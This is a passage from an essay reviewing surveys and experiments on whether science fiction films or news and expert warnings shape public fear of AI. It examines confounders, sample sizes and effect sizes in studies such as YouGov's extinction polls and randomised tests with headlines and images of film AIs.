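Political differences can also hide an effect. *In AI We Trust* (2025) used a representative American survey to study trust in the people and organisations that manage AI. The link between this trust and what people watched or read differed between liberals and conservatives. An average across the whole population could therefore be near zero even if news pushed the two groups in opposite directions.

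*The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation* reports a survey of 1,000 Americans about the 2024 presidential election. Four in five were worried to some degree about AI's role in election misinformation. The worry was unrelated to whether people had used tools such as ChatGPT, but it was greater among those who consumed more news, particularly on television, so news looks more important than experience. However, people who are anxious about an election may watch more news because of it, and worry about false stories about a candidate is very different from fear of human extinction.

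### AI users and young people

YouGov's April 2023 poll, which did ask about extinction, better supports the experience explanation. Of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often, 63% were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 37% of those who never used them.

Age is an obvious confounder, since 60% of adults under 30 were concerned but only 30% of those aged 65 and over. If age explained the whole gap and using AI made no difference, the figure for frequent users would be an average of the figures for their age groups. That average would be 60% if every frequent user were under 30, but many must have been older. So age probably explains only part of the gap, unless some middle-aged group was more worried than the young. This is uncertain because the whole sample was 1,000 people, which leaves the subgroups small, and YouGov did not compare users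 with non-users of the same age.

Experience of AI does not explain the age gap well, because young adults were also far more concerned than older people about asteroids and alien invasions, fears that do not come from using AI. When YouGov asked about the human race ending for any reason, 62% of under-30s and 29% of over-65s were concerned, almost the same split as for AI.

Frequent users and non-users were about equally concerned about nuclear weapons (70% and 69%), so frequent users were not simply more worried about everything. But ChatGPT was less than five months old, and people who already used such tools often had probably been reading about them too, so their concern may have come from the news. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, found that concern about AI also varied with gender and trust in science, so a proper test of the effect of experience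 would also need to account for both.

In the University of Delaware survey, 63% of people who used a voice assistant such as Siri or Alexa supported developing AI, compared with 51% of people who did not. People may find this older kind of AI more reassuring than a program that writes essays. However, according to *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Americans' views of AI science and scientists did not improve between 2024 and 2025, even as more people adopted AI applications.

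### Almost everyone has seen the films

All these surveys compare people who watch a lot of science fiction with people who watch less, and hardly anyone has avoided it altogether. In the CBS poll that Kelley and colleagues cite, only 19% had seen none of the AI films it asked about. If seeing one such film at the age of twelve is enough to leave a lasting fear, people who now watch science fiction every day will be no more afraid than people who watch it twice a year, and a survey will miss the effect. The 19% could serve as a comparison group, but they are likely to be unusual in other ways, and many will have seen a picture of the Terminator in a newspaper.

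These surveys asked about hours of science fiction as a whole, which also mixes frightening films with friendly ones. When Nader and colleagues asked which images of AI came to mind, more people chose helpful robots (647) than killer robots (527). A survey that counted only films about murderous machines might find a stronger link with fear.

### Asking people what influenced them

Negi, Negi and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Machines in Our Image*, asked 151 students at the Central University of Jammu in India whether films had had a significant impact on their views of AI, and 67.5% agreed. The paper's abstract calls films "a primary influence" on these students, but they were not asked to rank films against news or lectures. About half of the students (51%) watched two or fewer science fiction films a year, so at least 18% watched that few and still credited films with a significant impact.

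"Influence" also does not necessarily mean fear. *The Terminator* was a favourite among these students, yet their average concern about AI escaping human control was 2.82 out of 5, lower than their concern about unethical use (3.57). They agreed more strongly that science fiction helps people understand and adopt AI than that it frightens the public.

A student who credits a film with changing her mind has to guess what she would think if she had never seen it. She may credit the film because the question mentions films, or overlook one she saw as a child. In *A Survey of Beliefs and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Santos, Silva and colleagues, 2023), 113 of 121 respondents reported at least some influence from science fiction, an even higher share than in the Jammu study. The researchers had recruited partly on science fiction forums, and 59% of the sample expected AI to have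 a positive effect on their lives.

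## Experiments with fiction and with expert warnings

Experiments avoid the confounders in these surveys because chance decides who sees a film or a warning. If researchers toss a coin for each of 1,000 participants, the two groups will be similar even in ways nobody measured, which a regression cannot ensure. If the groups' attitudes later differ by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from what the researchers showed them.

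Several of the experiments on AI measured something other than fear, such as support for a policy or willingness to buy a robot.

### Reminding people of films, and showing them one

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether science fiction affects opinion on autonomous weapons, which can kill without a human making the decision. They published the experiment in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2018 and summarised it for Good Authority. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of Hollywood films and series, several of them about killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half answered this before the questions about weapons, and so had the films in mind, while the rest answered it afterwards. The reminder made no significant difference to opinion, and neither did calling the weapons "killer robots". Carpenter had already found that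 people supported a campaign against the weapons just as much when its name did not mention killer robots.

Young and Carpenter did find that people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and that the reminder strengthened their opposition. The link between viewing and opposition could have other causes, as in any survey. The effect of the reminder is better evidence, but it comes from a small part of the sample, and researchers who look at enough subgroups will usually find an effect in one of them by chance.

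When respondents explained their views, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical objections. Young and Carpenter concluded that people were afraid of the weapons themselves. That may be right, but the reminder is weak evidence for it, because a question about machines that decide whom to kill may have made both halves of the sample think of the Terminator.

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues used a stronger treatment, a whole film. They randomly assigned 56 people from introductory social science classes to watch one of two films. Twenty-nine watched *Robot and Frank*, in which an ageing jewel thief befriends his service robot, and 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed*, about journalists who interview the inventor of a time machine. People who had seen the robot film had a clearer idea of what humanlike robots are. Those with a clearer idea tended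 to feel more connected to such robots, and those who felt more connected were more willing to buy or use one. The results held two weeks later.

The researchers randomly assigned only the film, so the later steps, from a clear idea to a willingness to buy, could have other causes. With fewer than 30 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed anything but a fairly large effect. Still, it suggests that one film can affect how people think about a technology, and that the effect can last at least two weeks. In an earlier experiment by two of the same researchers, people who read a short story about a robot found the robot less eerie than people who read a leaflet about it. If stories about friendly robots make people more comfortable with robots, stories about murderous ones might make them less comfortable, but neither experiment tested that.

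### Reading warnings

The largest experiments on warnings used news headlines. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments, run between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people recruited online. All were American except for 1,500 Britons in the May experiment. Depending on their group, participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in subject but not in style.

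The table compares people who read about the threat to humanity with people who read nothing. "Capability" is how likely people thought AI was to cause a problem or to be able to cause it. The researchers planned to test 69 hypotheses. With that many tests, some results will look significant by chance, so the last column accounts for this.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Significant after correction |
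|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of causing catastrophe | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | No |
| Capability of causing present harms | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | No |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |
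| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |

Reading the headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. The only sign of distraction, the fall of 0.42 in May, did not recur in the larger June experiment. People still rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such stories could still divert funding or regulators' attention, which an experiment on individual readers cannot detect.

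This is the best evidence that news of this kind can raise concern about catastrophe, but it is indirect evidence about fear. Participants rated what AI could do, and a person can think AI is capable of causing a catastrophe without being afraid of it. The experiments also varied the topic of the headlines but not who gave the warning, so they cannot show whether a warning has more effect when it comes from a scientist.

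Reading longer warnings also seems to have a clear effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave some of their American participants excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks, one of which compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. The 97 people who read this "Doomsday" packet and passed a comprehension test changed their views substantially on a set of questions that included whether humans might lose control of AI. Another 718 people read neutral articles about AI, in versions that differed only in whether they described the systems in human terms, as if they think and decide. This difference in wording had little or no effect on what readers thought of AI. The warnings therefore changed readers' views more than the human terms did, which counts a little against the idea that people fear AI because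 they picture it as a character.

Reading about the dangers of AI does not always make people more afraid of it. Obozintsev (2018), in *From Skynet to Siri*, had 176 American students read a newspaper article about software that recognises emotions, in one of four versions that covered its dangers, its benefits, both or neither. The dangers did not make students significantly more worried or afraid, or more likely to think that AI could threaten the existence of the human race. But those dangers were prying by employers and insurance companies, which has little to do with extinction. Most students, whichever version they had read, described AI as a possible threat to humanity when asked what it brought to mind. Some mentioned films, and one wrote "robot monsters". They evidently had these ideas before the study, which took place more than four years before ChatGPT's release.

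Extinction may not be the most effective subject for a warning either. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue from a test of messages on 1,063 people that concern rises when campaigners talk about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. They work for organisations that campaign or advise campaigners, so they have a reason to want a particular answer but also a reason to get it right.

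### The letter calling for a pause

In April 2023 YouGov randomly assigned poll respondents different wordings of a question about the six-month pause that technology leaders had called for in an open letter. When the question didn't mention the letter, 57% supported a pause and 22% opposed it. When it mentioned the letter and the risks it cited, 61% supported a pause and 19% opposed it. When it also said that critics thought the letter overstated the risks, 60% supported a pause and 20% opposed it.

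The poll had 1,000 respondents, so about 333 saw each version. The margin of error on the difference between 57% and 61% is 1.96 × √(0.57 × 0.43/333 + 0.61 × 0.39/333), or roughly 7.5 points. The letter could therefore have raised support by up to about 11 points or lowered it by up to about three. The sample was too small to distinguish a small effect from a moderate one, although YouGov concluded that the wording had little effect.

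Everyone in the test had also just answered YouGov's questions about extinction, so even the people who saw no mention of the letter had been thinking about the danger it described before they were asked about a pause. The test measured support for a policy rather than fear. Someone might want a pause to protect jobs, or be terrified of AI but think a pause would be useless.

YouGov had asked the question about the letter in a larger poll earlier that month, and 69% supported a pause, eight points more than when the test used the same wording. The timing or the surrounding questions may have mattered more than whether the question mentioned the letter.

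### A film villain next to a warning

None of these experiments compares a film with an expert's warning. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) comes closest. It used the same March 2020 survey of 1,936 Americans as Brewer and colleagues' study of viewing habits. Everyone read a definition of AI, along with text and pictures that were each assigned at random. The text was a sentence saying that AI could solve many of the world's problems, one saying that it "could spell the end of humanity", both or neither. The pictures showed Siri and Alexa, two friendly robots, or menacing film AIs (the Skynet logo, a Terminator and Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film). Some people saw no pictures.

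Support for AI, measured on a scale from 0 to 4, averaged 2.50 among people who read neither sentence, 2.41 among those who read the warning, 2.59 among those who read the optimistic sentence and 2.55 among those who read both. Only the difference between the warning and optimistic groups was statistically significant. The pictures made no significant difference by themselves, so people who saw the Terminator were about as supportive as people who saw Siri.

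The combination of picture and text mattered more. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the film villains with the warning, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw Siri and Alexa with the optimistic sentence. This gap probably exaggerates the effect, because it compares the two most extreme of sixteen groups of about 120 people each, and chance alone would produce a gap of roughly 0.3 points between the highest and lowest. But the extremes were the groups one would have predicted, and the effect of the text depended on the picture to a statistically significant degree.

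If the result is real, the film may make the warning vivid, and the warning may give people a reason to take the film seriously. A newspaper that prints a picture of the Terminator next to a scientist's warning gives its readers the same combination.

However, the experiment is not an even comparison of fiction and expert warnings. The warning began "Some say" and was not attributed to an expert, while the films appeared only as still pictures. The warning also made a claim that readers could accept or reject, whereas readers who saw a picture of Ultron had to work out how it related to their opinion of AI. A fairer test would show one group a film clip and another an interview of the same length with a named researcher, then ask both groups how afraid they were of extinction.

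### What a single exposure can show

All these experiments measure the effect of one more exposure on people who have already had many. Suppose films had raised the share of people afraid of AI from 20% to 45% over forty years. Researchers who now showed a picture of the Terminator to half of a sample might find 46% afraid in that half and 45% in the other. They would correctly report an effect of one point, although films had caused 25 points of the fear. They would get the same result if films had caused none of it and the picture had merely unsettled a few people. So small effects in people who already know such stories neither refute nor support the fiction explanation.

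In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) note that images from science fiction spread through stock photos, memes and conversation to people who have never seen the films. They interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, 45 of whom did not like science fiction. When asked to imagine a very bad future with AI, many still named *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. Most did not expect the plots to come true but thought that milder versions of the same problems might. Such students have taken ideas from films, but seeing another picture of a Terminator would hardly change their minds.

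The same problem affects experiments on warnings, since most of Hoes and Gilardi's participants had probably already seen similar headlines by 2024. A survey at Harvard in March 2026 suggests that warnings have less effect on people who already know the subject well. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, questioned 89 people before and after Soares gave a talk arguing that advanced AI would threaten humanity with extinction. Their average estimate of the probability of extinction or something similarly bad rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. It rose by 12 points among people who had heard a little about the subject before and by three among those who had heard a great deal. The survey had no comparison group, and some of the audience may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker.

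The well-informed attendees did not arrive with higher estimates than the newcomers, which doesn't fit the idea that they changed their estimates less because earlier warnings had already persuaded them. But the talk was about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and newcomers who chose to attend were probably already worried.

A single session also can't show whether the effect of reading five headlines fades within days or builds up as people see more each week. Hou and colleagues found no effect from wording in one sitting, but they note that it might still matter after months. Experiments can also exaggerate effects. Hou and colleagues paid people $16.50 to read and tested them on what they had read, while most people who see a warning about AI on their phones can scroll past it.
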